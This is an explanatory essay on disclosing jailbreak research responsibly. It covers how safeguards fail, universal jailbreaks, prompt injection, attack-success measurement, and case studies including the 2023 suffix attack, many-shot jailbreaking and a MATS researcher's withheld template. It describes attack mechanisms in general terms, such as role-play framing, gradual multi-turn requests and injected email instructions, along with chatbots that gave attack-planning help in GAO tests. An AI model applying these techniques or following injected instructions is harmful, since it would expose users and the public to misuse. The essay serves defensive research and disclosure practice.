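# Presenting jailbreak research responsibly: simulated demonstrations, withheld prompts and outputs, and disclosure

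## What a jailbreak is and why it has to be shown

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an artificial intelligence (AI) model so that it does something its developer has tried to prevent. Most jailbreak research concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. A developer wants such a model to help with chemistry homework but not with a chemical weapon, so it adds safeguards, meaning anything that stops the model from giving harmful help. Researchers look for jailbreaks so that developers can fix the weaknesses before people who want to misuse the model find them. Researchers who find a jailbreak must then decide how much of it to show, and to whom.

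### How safeguards work and how they fail

The basic safeguard is trained refusal. The developer trains the model on examples of harmful requests until it refuses them, and hopes it will also refuse harmful requests it hasn't seen. It usually does. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, attributes the remaining failures to the nature of machine learning, since a model learns from examples only an approximate boundary between what to refuse and what to answer, which better data can sharpen but never make exact. A jailbreak exploits a place where the boundary is wrong. In *Explained*, a newspaper guide from November 2026, Kumari attributes the weakness to the tension between two aims of training, following instructions and refusing some of them. An attacker may present the request as fiction or role-play, disguise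 its wording, or approach it gradually over several exchanges.

Developers who run a model on their own servers can add further safeguards around it. They can use a classifier, a program that sorts text into allowed and forbidden, to check the user's request before the model answers, and another to check the answer before the user gets it. Other classifiers work on the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor that reasoning. They can also suspend the accounts of people who keep trying to jailbreak the model.

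For an attack on a layered system to succeed, the request must look harmless to the first classifier but remain intelligible to the model, the model must comply, and the answer must pass the second classifier. Even if a disguised request gets past the first classifier, the second can still catch a plainly worded answer. These classifiers can't secure an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters and run it without them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests both open-weight and closed models. Its researcher Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

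Stricter filters also block innocent people, and a model that refused everything would resist every jailbreak but be useless. CNAS notes that Anthropic deliberately tuned the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5 to be cautious, knowing that harmless requests would sometimes trigger them. Some tests therefore score both kinds of error. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes BioTIER, a set of 542 hazardous and benign biology prompts, with one score for refusing the hazardous prompts and another for answering the benign ones.

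### Universal and narrow jailbreaks, and prompt injection

A narrow jailbreak gets a model to answer one or a few harmful requests. A universal jailbreak works for many, and the attacker changes only the request inside the same surrounding text. Someone who could never have devised that text can still paste a request into it. Davies says his team is concerned with jailbreaks that repeatedly produce accurate help, rather than a single toxic reply, because harmful projects take many exchanges with a model.

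Sources draw the line between the two kinds differently. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study by the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the test requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses a scale instead. Its draft of November 2026, as described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, gives a score of zero to a jailbreak that works for one specific action and cannot be extended to others, and three to one that works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack. A jailbreak that got a model to answer every kind of chemical weapons question and nothing else would be universal by Timm and colleagues' definition, but would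 fall outside the Forum's cyber scale. The meaning of a claim that a model has "no universal jailbreaks" therefore depends on the definition used.

A prompt injection often uses the same techniques as a jailbreak, but the person typing is usually the victim, whereas in a jailbreak they are the attacker. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads on someone else's behalf, such as a web page or an email. For example, an assistant summarising a mailbox might read a message telling it to forward the mailbox to a stranger. Vulnerability varies widely between models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports tests in which up to 15 injection attacks compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time.

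### How researchers measure success

Researchers usually test a jailbreak by applying it to a set of harmful requests and judging which of the model's answers give harmful help. The attack success rate is the share of requests that get such an answer.

Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as a successful jailbreak. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) compares an older method with a newer one. The older method searches each answer for stock phrases of refusal and records a success if it finds none. This takes little compute but is crude, because it counts confident nonsense as a success and treats an answer that opens with an apology and then explains everything as a refusal. The newer method uses a second AI model, the judge, to score the answer's content.

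Timm and colleagues used 360 requests, 72 for each area. Half were technical questions whose content is harmful whatever the stated purpose, and half had a plainly harmful aim. Three automated judges scored every answer between 0 and 1: one for how fully it complied, one for whether it addressed the request, and one for how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least 0.75 on each of the first two measures and 0.5 on the third. To check the judges, the researchers labelled 600 answers by hand, and the judges' verdicts matched 89% of those labels. The judges wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the real successes, so the setup is strongly biased towards undercounting successes.

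An invented example shows what such errors do. Suppose a test has 100 requests, 50 on cyberattacks and 50 on biology, and the judges count 40 successes in cyber and 5 in biology. The attack success rate is 45%. By area it is 80% and 10%, so under the 75% rule this jailbreak is universal, even though it failed more often than it worked. Now suppose that on a second model the same jailbreak really works for 45 of the 50 biology requests, or 90%. In biology the judges of Timm and colleagues missed 33% of real successes. At that rate they would find about 30 of the 45, which makes 60%, and the jailbreak would not count as universal. An attacker could rely on it nine times out of ten. (Real errors need not fall so evenly. A jailbreak that draws out very explicit answers may be easier to judge.)

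Other choices also affect the figure. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) counted a success only when at least four of five judge models agreed. SecureBio found that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 attacks against ten models and found that success varied so much between attacks that a model with a good overall score could still be highly vulnerable to a particular attack.

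A high success rate also doesn't measure how good the answers are, because a convoluted jailbreak can make a model worse at its task. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured this loss for 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models. The small Haiku 4.5 lost on average 33.1% of its benchmark performance, while the much stronger Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting. Degraded performance is therefore an unreliable safeguard, and it becomes less reliable as models improve.

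### How well current models hold up

In 2026, developers' models differ widely in how easily they can be jailbroken. In June and July, Timm and colleagues combined 67 known techniques into 1,000 random attacks, plus 500 that an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to find its flaws) put together by hand. The random attacks included 63 universal jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding each one cost an estimated $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Of the 500 expert attacks, 385 were universal against Grok and 231 against Gemini. Neither set contained a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

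That zero comes only from static attacks, meaning that nobody adjusted them in response to what the target model did. The study found no universal jailbreak for the older GPT-5.5 either, although UK AISI had found one in April within six hours of work, according to CNAS. OpenAI may have repaired the flaw by the summer, or static attacks may be too weak to find what a patient expert can. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* gives some support to the second explanation. Static disguises had almost no effect on the three Anthropic models it covers, and most of the successful attacks were ones that adapted as they went. Its figures also count against the assumption that each release is safer than the last. On the two families of attack that all three models faced, the success rate was 2.72% for Fable 5, 5.76% for the older Opus 4.8, and 8.19% for Fable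 5.1, the newest.

The most recent results come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, it lists a 1.4% chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards for chemical weapons and a 2.9% chance for biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the figures are 5.7% and 6.2%. In a public contest the same month, participants made 5.7 million attempts, 2.8% of which succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least.

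These rates are low, but they are per attempt. If each attempt independently had a 1.4% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 tries. Real attempts are not independent, and one success is far from a universal jailbreak, but attackers do try again. Researchers at Cisco make this objection to single-prompt tests in a study covered by Infosecurity Magazine's *All Major LLMs Exposed to Multi-Turn Manipulation, Warn Researchers*. They found no model that was completely safe when the conversation could continue.

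Over the long run, jailbreaking has been getting harder. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart and found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the better protected one. Davies says the time rose from about ten minutes to about seven hours. The institute has still found weaknesses in every system it has tested.

### Who needs to see an attack

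Developers have the strongest claim to see the attack itself. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that a company can usually produce a fix once it learns of a jailbreak. Its engineers can hardly test that fix against an attack they cannot run. They also need to know why the attack works. A 2025 post on ICLR Blogposts, a forum for machine-learning researchers, points out that patching one attack leaves the underlying weakness in place, so a slightly altered version gets through.

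Students and new researchers learn mostly from an attack's mechanism. The same post criticizes jailbreak research for becoming a contest for slightly higher success rates, and suggests asking whether a new attack reveals a previously unknown weakness. Answering that question teaches a student something about why safeguards fail, and the answer does not depend on which harmful request the attack carried. Evaluators, who compare models or check other people's claims, need the test requests or a fair description of them, the rule for counting a success, the judge's error rates, and separate results for each attack.

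Officials have to decide how seriously to take a jailbreak report. In June 2026, the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak whose severity was in dispute. CNAS proposes that officials ask how many kinds of request a jailbreak works for, whether it survives long conversations and multi-step tasks, how dangerous the released material is, and how many people could obtain or reproduce the method. Officials can answer these questions without reading the prompt, but someone they trust must have run it. The public needs even less detail. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* mentions only "a general way of getting round a model's safety rules" and the finding that every system tested remains vulnerable to some form of bypass.

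People have good reason to doubt a bare claim that a jailbreak works, but the evidence that would convince them may also help an attacker. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, faced this problem when it tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. Its investigators posed as ordinary users and asked for help planning either a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. All four systems refused at first, but all four gave usable information in under 12 hours of testing, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. GAO published the result on 18 November in *Artificial Intelligence*, a report meant to inform legislators. It withheld the prompts, did not say which system had produced which plan, and left out where one plan would have placed a vehicle, so that the report "could not serve as a blueprint",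 in the words of Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock*.

The senator who had requested the test took the threat as proven. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*, OpenAI objected that the report did not consistently separate what ChatGPT had contributed from what the investigators had supplied or found elsewhere, and Anthropic asked whether the systems had given any advantage over an ordinary internet search. GAO replied that a comparison with search would be useful but was outside its remit. An outside reader would need the full transcripts to check OpenAI's objection, and GAO had good reason to withhold them.

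Leaving out the prompt does not remove all the risk. Timm and colleagues built most of their attacks from public sources but seldom copied a published prompt word for word, because they expected developers to have blocked the well-known ones. Instead, they wrote new prompts that used the same mechanisms. A capable attacker can do the same with any explanation clear enough to teach from.

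## When an explanation becomes a working exploit

An explanation of a jailbreak becomes a working exploit when a reader can use it against a deployed model with little further effort. Some explanations give only the general idea, while others include the full text an attacker would paste into a chatbot. Between these extremes, whether an explanation is a working exploit depends on which parts of the attack it includes and how hard the missing parts are to work out.

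Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) point out in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that AI researchers have more choices than publishing everything or nothing. They can release basic insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained models or easy-to-use tools, and each of these helps different people. Researchers can also release a single jailbreak at different levels of detail, and the level they choose affects whom they help.

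### The parts of a demonstration

The table lists the seven parts of a full demonstration, roughly in order of how readily an attacker could use them, but the last part, the model's output, is dangerous for a different reason from the rest.

| Part | What a learner gains | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| The technique's name, such as "role-play" | A way to group similar attacks and look them up | A search term that may lead to examples elsewhere |
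| The mechanism, or why the attack works | An understanding of the weakness and of why a fix might fail | A direction for experiments, and sometimes most of the attack |
| The structure of the prompt: its components and their order | The connection between the mechanism and real text | A plan to fill in with their own words |
| The template: finished wording with a gap for the request | Little beyond the structure | An attack they can reuse without understanding it |
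| The completed prompt, with a harmful request in the gap | A way to check the claim by running it | A ready attack for one request, and a template for others |
| Code that generates prompts | A way to repeat the experiment or test a new safeguard | New prompts after developers block the old ones |
| The model's output | Evidence of how badly the safeguards failed | The harmful information itself |

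Going from a prompt's structure to its template helps an attacker more than any other step. With only the structure, they have to write the prompt, test it and revise it when it fails, but they can paste a template as it is. The template adds little for a student who already knows what each component of the prompt does, unless they are studying the wording itself or need examples to train a classifier.

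A completed prompt is nearly as useful as a template to an attacker with a different goal, who can delete the request to recover the template. The completed prompt looks worse than the template because it names something harmful.

Code keeps an attack useful for longer, because developers can block a particular prompt once they have seen it, but someone with the program can generate another. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that code mostly benefits less capable people, since experts who have the paper could rebuild the code anyway. A new idea helps experts more, at least those who couldn't quite have reached it themselves. In both cases, the people who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not skilled enough to have discovered it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". For a template, this includes anyone who can copy and paste.

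A jailbreak's output can harm people who never attack a model, or help them harm others. If a model has given accurate instructions for making a weapon, a reader can follow them without knowing how anyone obtained them, even after the model is repaired. The output also reveals very little about how to get more of it. A presenter therefore has to judge the prompt and the output separately. A demonstration that gets a chatbot to insult its user may have a harmless output, but its prompt may work just as well for a request about explosives. The output of an old attack on a retired model may still be dangerous even if the prompt is now useless. Some prompts carry both risks because they contain harmful text themselves.

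Most presenters also can't tell how dangerous a technical answer is. A computer scientist who shows a page of chemistry as proof that the safeguards failed may be showing nonsense or a usable procedure, and would need a chemist to find out which.

### Why software flaws are easier to describe safely

Someone who finds a flaw in a program can usually name the affected versions, explain the programming error and describe what an attacker could do with it. They can do this without supplying exploit code, which is a program that carries out the attack. An attacker who has only the description still has to find the faulty lines, write code that triggers the error, and make it run reliably on other people's machines. That takes training, and a small mistake can make the attack fail. Exploit code removes most of this work. Shevlane and Dafoe note that with the right code, some software flaws take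 very little expertise to exploit.

Software flaws are also easier to fix than weaknesses in AI models. A software maker can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. After that, the description of the flaw is mostly of historical interest. A developer that hosts its own AI model can also change it centrally, but a patch for one jailbreak tends to leave the underlying weakness in place. An explanation of the mechanism can therefore stay useful to attackers long after the prompt has stopped working.

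Shevlane and Dafoe also discuss a case involving physical locks, which resembles jailbreaks more closely. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any one of its ordinary keys. Anyone who had a key to the building and could cut new ones needed little more than this explanation to carry out the attack. Owners had no simple and fully effective remedy short of giving up their master-key systems, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths accused the researcher of irresponsibility, but he came from computer security, where publication was normal.

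Two well-known papers show that a good explanation is enough to reproduce some jailbreaks but not others. Many jailbreaks consist of ordinary language, and a model doesn't need exact syntax to understand a prompt, so a reader who understands the trick might be able to rebuild it in their own words without the original.

### The 2023 suffix paper

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that searches for a string of characters, called a suffix, to add to the end of a request. The same suffix can work for many different requests and on models other than the ones used to find it. It often reads like garbled text. Nobody could write one just from knowing how the method works, because finding it takes a long calculation on a model whose parameters the attacker can see.

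Before publishing, the researchers shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. They then released the paper, the code and some example prompts. Wang defended that decision in a university lecture, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs*. He argued that a chatbot that says mean things did little harm at the time, but that autonomous agents built on the same models could do much more. He said the team wanted people to know about the weakness before they rushed to build such agents.

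The team withheld some material, but not consistently. They avoided quoting full prompts when discussing their results, and they cut the detailed dangerous instructions from a figure that shows harmful answers. But the caption of another figure points to complete transcripts in an appendix. On their project website, Zou and colleagues included exact strings alongside answers chosen because they were vague enough to do relatively little harm. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a blog post about the paper, Willison reported that he tried one of the team's strings on ChatGPT, which required no knowledge of the method, and that it worked as described.

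Zou and colleagues justified full disclosure partly by arguing that the techniques were simple, had appeared in similar forms before, and "ultimately would be discoverable by any dedicated team". They added that other jailbreaks were already circulating widely, so theirs did little extra harm for the time being. The point about dedicated teams supports publishing the idea better than publishing the code. Such teams could have written the code themselves, so its release most helped people who lacked that ability. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a publication only by its effect on the most capable wrongdoers.

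The researchers expected the published strings to stop working once companies had reacted. The code lasted longer, and it became easier to use even though the idea behind it stayed the same. According to the project's update notes, reproduced on the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, the team added a demonstration notebook in August 2023 and a year later announced a faster version that users could install as a package. Shevlane and Dafoe had described this effect in 2020, writing that even a publication without practical tools will often trigger further work that makes the knowledge easier to apply.

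Defenders also used the release. The ICLR Blogposts post notes that researchers still test robustness with the original suffix method rather than its slightly improved successors. *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a later summary of the project, credits the work with setting off a "gold rush" of research into both jailbreaking and defence. That is the team's own assessment, and it doesn't separate the effect of the paper from that of the code.

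### The 2024 many-shot paper

Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) announced an attack that exploits the very long inputs newer models accept. Anthropic called the attack "disarmingly simple", and its announcement explains how to construct it in a few sentences of plain English. Anyone who understands those sentences knows what to build. In the full paper, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) admit that malicious people can easily adopt the method.

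Anthropic briefed other AI developers before publishing the attack. Anil and colleagues met with many large language model providers before submitting the paper to a conference, and presented possible fixes along with the attack. Anthropic had also shared the details confidentially with academics and researchers at competing companies, and had added protections to its own systems. Its reasons for publishing resemble those of the 2023 team. The attack was simple, other researchers had already studied shorter versions of it, and someone else would probably discover it soon. Anthropic also hoped more researchers would help find a fix, which was proving difficult, and it preferred to work on the problem before models became capable of catastrophic harm.

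The paper explains the method, measures its success and prints some examples of the material used in the prompts, but it comes with no code or dataset. In the checklist that the conference requires, Anil and colleagues explained that the code, data and models were proprietary. Under the checklist's question about safeguards against misuse, they cited the fix they had tested and their warning to other companies, but did not mention the missing code.

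They had little reason to, because the code wasn't the hard part. A separate part of the team repeated the attack on a public set of test requests, using different code and slightly different design choices, and reached consistent conclusions. This "unofficial replication", as the team called it, is weaker evidence than one by outsiders, because colleagues can ask each other questions that outsiders can't. But it shows that the attack doesn't depend on one particular program.

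Anthropic was more careful than Zou and colleagues about which files it released, but the difference in what readers could do afterwards is smaller. Publishing Anthropic's code would have added little to its explanation. If Zou and colleagues had withheld their code and strings, most readers would have needed to do a lot of programming to use the algorithm.

### Rebuilding an attack from its description

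The use of ordinary language in jailbreaks therefore explains only part of how they differ from software flaws. An explanation reveals the difficult part of an attack if that part was thinking of the idea, but a reader who has only the explanation must still repeat any long search for wording that works.

AI systems can now do some of this work. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, AI agents turned 30 published attacks into running programs, usually with success rates close to the published ones. For eight of the attacks, the agents worked only from the text of the paper that described it. Withholding code gives less protection than it used to, because an attacker who can't program may be able to have an agent write the code from the paper.

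Withholding code still makes complicated attacks harder to reproduce. The same team rebuilt five attacks with and without the original code. The code added about five percentage points to the success rate of two of them, but almost 50 to that of the most elaborate. It mostly supplied small settings and details that the papers had left out. The five attacks were not a random sample, since the team chose some of them because their rebuilt versions had done especially well. Still, it is plausible that readers lose more without the code when an attack depends on many small choices.

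Most of the study's comparisons with published figures used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old models. A high success rate therefore shows that the agents copied the attack faithfully, but it is weak evidence about today's safeguards. The study also left out attacks that need access to a model's internal calculations, so it didn't test whether agents could rebuild the 2023 suffix method from its paper.

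More importantly, the agents often had the wording of the attack. Many jailbreak papers print their templates, and the agents had instructions to copy these exactly. The experiment shows what happens when researchers keep their code private but publish the prompts. Whether an agent could rebuild an attack from its mechanism alone remains untested, but skilled people such as Timm and colleagues can write new prompts around a known mechanism.

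The agents ran on commercial models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers could train such models to refuse to build attacks, but safety researchers have good reasons to request them, and a model would struggle to tell these requests from malicious ones. The *Jailbreak Foundry* team published its system while acknowledging that it may make attacks easier to reproduce and run at scale.

### How to find the boundary

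The boundary between an explanation and a working exploit is better judged by how much skill, time and trial and error a reader would still need to produce a working attack than by a fixed row in the table. For the suffix attack, the boundary lies somewhere after the mechanism, because a reader who fully understands the method still has a lot to do. For the many-shot attack, the mechanism itself is close to the boundary.

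Skill means what the reader must be able to do without help, such as writing a convincing prompt or getting a program to run. It no longer includes things an AI assistant will do for them. Time includes both the reader's work and the computer's. The agents in *Jailbreak Foundry* needed 28 minutes per attack on average, so work that once took days of programming may now take much less time. Trial means the attempts a reader must make before something works. Developers can do the most about trial, since attackers may lose their account with each failed attempt on a hosted model, though they can make unlimited attempts on an open-weight model.

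The answer also depends on the reader. A talk may teach experienced red-teamers nothing they couldn't have worked out, but its slides, once online, reach people who could use the attack and would never have thought of it themselves. Presenters should keep those people in mind.

Suppose a lecturer prepares two slides on the same jailbreak. The first explains that a model may fail to recognise a harmful request when it arrives in an unfamiliar form. To use that explanation, a student would have to choose a form, write a prompt, and probably fail many times before succeeding. The second slide shows the full wording of a successful prompt with the harmful request blacked out. A student could photograph it and type it into a chatbot within minutes. Neither slide is harmful to read, but the second is a working exploit if the attack still succeeds on a model that people use.

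A research group can measure the gap between its draft and a working exploit by giving the draft to a competent colleague who doesn't know the attack, or to an AI agent, and asking them to rebuild the attack against a test model that the group has permission to attack. If they succeed in an afternoon, many readers could too, and the group has more to remove. If they fail after a week, the draft is safer, though only against people with similar skills and tools. The result will also go out of date. A developer may widen the gap by blocking the attack, or someone may close it by releasing an easy-to-use version of the code, as happened with the suffix method.

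## Withholding prompts and outputs

Researchers must decide what to take out when a draft is too close to a working exploit. They withhold material in five main ways, often combining several, and each reduces a different danger.

Redacting outputs means cutting some or all of the harmful text from the model's answers. This avoids publishing information such as a usable procedure for making a weapon. It doesn't weaken the attack, because anyone who has the prompt can get the answer again.

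Removing the prompt stops readers from pasting the attack into a chatbot. This precaution works best against people who couldn't write such a prompt themselves. Researchers differ over how much to remove. Some leave out the whole prompt, as one team did with attacks written as poems. Others replace only the harmful request with a placeholder, which leaves a template that anyone can reuse.

Some researchers publish only overall success rates, leaving out the individual requests and answers and sometimes which model did what. This gives an attacker no help in choosing a target or a topic. GAO, for example, declined to say which chatbot had produced which plan. Withholding the models' names also keeps customers and officials from learning which developer has the problem.

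Delaying release gives developers time to fix the weakness before attackers learn of it, so it helps only if developers use that time. It does little for open-weight models, since nobody can patch the copies already in use.

Giving access on request keeps the material from the general public but lets chosen readers work with it. The protection depends on how well someone checks the applicants and how carefully the applicants store what they receive, since nobody can recall a file after sending it.

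### The MATS jailbreak

In August 2025 a researcher at MATS, a research training programme, was working on ways to detect AI systems that secretly act against their users' wishes, and he planned to publish his code. On 9 September he began to wonder whether someone could misuse one of the prompts in it. Within two or three hours he had turned that prompt into a jailbreak that worked reliably on one model. After about three days he had confirmed that it worked, without model-specific changes, on three of the four leading models he tried. The jailbreak was a template that could be used with any harmful request.

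He began warning developers that month and published an account in 2026 that left out the template. By then he had tested it on 23 models from seven providers, using 179 requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. He sent each request once on its own and once inside the template. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1, and he counted only perfect scores as successes. On the nine most vulnerable models, the template succeeded with 84% to 100% of the requests. It worked for all 179 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, and for none on three newer Anthropic models. On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it worked for 34% of requests when the model used little reasoning and 25% when it used a lot.

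He published these rates for every model, broken down by type of harm. He also printed the opening lines and section headings of six harmful answers, but removed the quantities, procedures and technical details that a reader could act on. Where he cut something from his own text, he wrote "REDACTED" and briefly described what was missing.

One of those redactions shows how much of an experiment can still be reported. To learn which parts of the prompt mattered, he removed one component at a time and reran the tests. In his account, he numbered the six components instead of naming them. Readers can see that removing component 1 lowered the success rate by 98 percentage points on Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 49 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that removing component 6 made almost no difference on any model. They can infer that a filter aimed at one component might stop the attack on one model and only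 weaken it on another, but a developer would need the components' names to build that filter.

The researcher gave the template to the affected laboratories he could reach. AI safety institutes and affected laboratories can request the unredacted account through a form that asks for a name, an organisation and the intended use.

He gave several reasons for publishing as much as he did. Other people had already documented every technique in the prompt. The results for each model could help defenders immediately, and he wanted the public to know that current models were still vulnerable to this kind of attack. He was withholding the template, which he considered the main hazard, and he had tried to warn all the affected developers first. Some had fixed the problem, while others had kept releasing new models without fixing it.

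He also admitted that he did not know what level of detail was safe, and worried that a malicious reader could rebuild a similar attack from even his general description. He was uneasy about naming the weakest models, since this puts pressure on their developers but also tells attackers which models to target. He was somewhat reassured that Timm and colleagues had published at a similar level of detail. He thought it was a bad sign that an independent researcher had to settle such questions alone, and he has since helped write proposals for better reporting channels.

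His argument that the attack contained nothing new is sound for the individual techniques but less convincing for their combination. By his own account, his tests contribute evidence that known techniques still work when combined, so an attacker could learn from a list of them what to combine. The list probably doesn't help much, though, because Timm and colleagues produced universal jailbreaks for less than $300 each by trying random combinations, and an attacker willing to spend that much wouldn't have needed it.

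The low price also limits what he gained by withholding the template. Withholding it mainly denies a jailbreak to people who want one for free and would not know how to search for their own. They probably far outnumber the people who would run a search, so he was still right to withhold it.

The episode also has a lesson for researchers who don't see their work as jailbreak research. He had built the original prompt for safety research and nearly published it with the rest of his code. Turning his tool into a working jailbreak was a few hours' work. He now advises others to ask, before they release a tool that makes models misbehave under controlled conditions, how many changes would make it a working jailbreak.

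### What four papers kept back

Academic authors face the same choices and often explain them in an ethics statement. Four papers from 2026 show how little they agree on what to remove.

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) withholds every prompt that produced a jailbreak and the descriptions of two of its five harmful goals. It names only the general kinds of framing that worked. Owiredu-Ashley argued that the exact wording could help attackers without helping researchers as much. Researchers who want to repeat the work can ask him for the prompts.

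Yet he also announced the release of his code and of the model he had trained to write attack prompts. The tool succeeded in only four of 15 conversations, and running a model of that size takes expensive hardware. But like the code for the suffix attack, such a tool stays useful after developers have blocked the first prompts, which makes it more durable than the prompts he withheld.

In *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) released their code and a "desensitized" library of templates, with placeholders for the harmful requests. They put the models' raw answers in an encrypted archive and reserved the password for the paper's reviewers. Encrypting dangerous outputs is a sensible precaution, but the placeholders achieve very little, because the package also contains the harmful requests used in the tests, which come from a public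 collection.

*REPRO* (2026), by Alotaibi and Ahmed, also uses placeholders in a list of short attack patterns. Elsewhere, they print one complete prompt and the start of the model's answer to show that their attacks produce harmful answers, not just answers wrongly scored as harmful. But they cut the answer short "for ethical reasons", and most of what remains is the model working out how to begin, so readers can't tell how harmful the answer was. An expert's description of the full answer would have been better evidence and would have let them leave out the prompt.

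Authors also disagree about whom to tell. Wang and colleagues sent their findings to OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic on 21 January 2026, before submitting the paper, and were still in contact with them at submission. They did not list Meta among the companies they told, although they tested one of its open-weight Llama models.

Owiredu-Ashley did not report his results to any developer, reasoning that the framings were widely known and that he had found no new technical flaw. This seems inconsistent with his reason for withholding the prompts. If the exact wording would help an attacker, the developer whose model answered it could also use it to test a fix.

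In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) studied prompt injection rather than jailbreaks, and their main precaution was to delay release. When they posted their preprint, they had not finished notifying the companies whose products they had attacked, so they withheld their dataset, attack generator and product-specific details until they had notified every company and given it a standard period to make repairs. After that, they plan to give the generator to vetted researchers who ask for it.

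Szczepaniak and colleagues' policy is the most cautious of the four, but it delayed only the release of the data. The preprint names nine commercial products, reports that the attack succeeded in 43% to 83% of trials on them, and explains the general idea with examples. A company still waiting to be notified could have learned of the problem from the preprint, and so could an attacker.

### What authors report and what conferences require

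In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) audited a wider sample of 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 about AI agents that break into computer systems with little or no human help. These papers are not about jailbreaking, but the agents run on language models that may refuse to attack anything, so some of the researchers had to get past a model's safeguards before their experiments could work.

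Happe and Cito found that 57% of the papers recognised that the work was dual-use, but only 15% reported a concrete measure against misuse. They counted three kinds of measure: reporting a flaw or a bypassed safeguard to someone who could fix it, restricting access, and giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Far more papers, 91%, described how the researchers had stopped the agent from doing damage during the experiment, for example by confining it to an isolated network.

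Nine papers, or 17%, reported bypassing a model's safeguards, and none reported telling the model's provider. In three papers, researchers did contact providers about dangerous abilities they had observed, so such contact was possible. Happe and Cito conclude that researchers have come to see a bypass as a by-product that isn't worth reporting. They trace the habit to two early papers, one of them their own, which they had used as starting points for part of their search.

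They also found that half of the papers made code or attack prompts public. In the other half, only four said that they were withholding code or restricting access for security reasons, and 23 didn't mention whether the code was available. This silence is hard to interpret, because the authors may have feared misuse, had commercial reasons, or never got round to tidying up their files. A paper that states what is missing and why, as the MATS researcher did with his marked cuts, lets readers judge whether the omission protects anyone.

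The audit covers only what authors wrote, so some may have reported a bypass without mentioning it. Happe and Cito call a missing item a gap in reporting, not an accusation. The finding about providers also may not carry over to jailbreak research, where the bypass is the main result and authors have more reason to report it. Zou and colleagues, Anthropic, and Wang and colleagues all told developers about theirs.

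Security conferences now ask authors for more. The table gives the 2026 rules of six conferences, as Happe and Cito summarise them. "Conditional" means a conference requires the item only in certain cases, or merely encourages it.

| Conference | Titled ethics section | Weighing of benefits and harms | Mitigations | Discussion of misuse | Reporting of flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Required | Required | Required | Conditional | Conditional |
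| IEEE S&P | Required | Conditional | Conditional | No rule | Conditional |
| IEEE EuroS&P | No rule | Required | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| ACM CCS | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| NDSS | Conditional | Required | Conditional | No rule | Conditional |
| ACM AsiaCCS | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |

All six conferences reserve the right to reject a paper on ethical grounds, including AsiaCCS, which gives authors only a sentence or two of guidance. USENIX Security demands the most. Authors must consider everyone the work affects, list their mitigations or admit which risks remain, and explain why they went ahead. CCS refers authors to the USENIX rules when a paper raises ethical questions.

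None of the six requires every author to discuss misuse. Happe and Cito doubt that the rules will change much, because an author can meet most of them by describing a harm without doing anything to prevent it. They want conferences to ask authors directly what they released and how the paper helps defenders. They also think authors should report a bypassed safeguard to the provider, as they would any other flaw.

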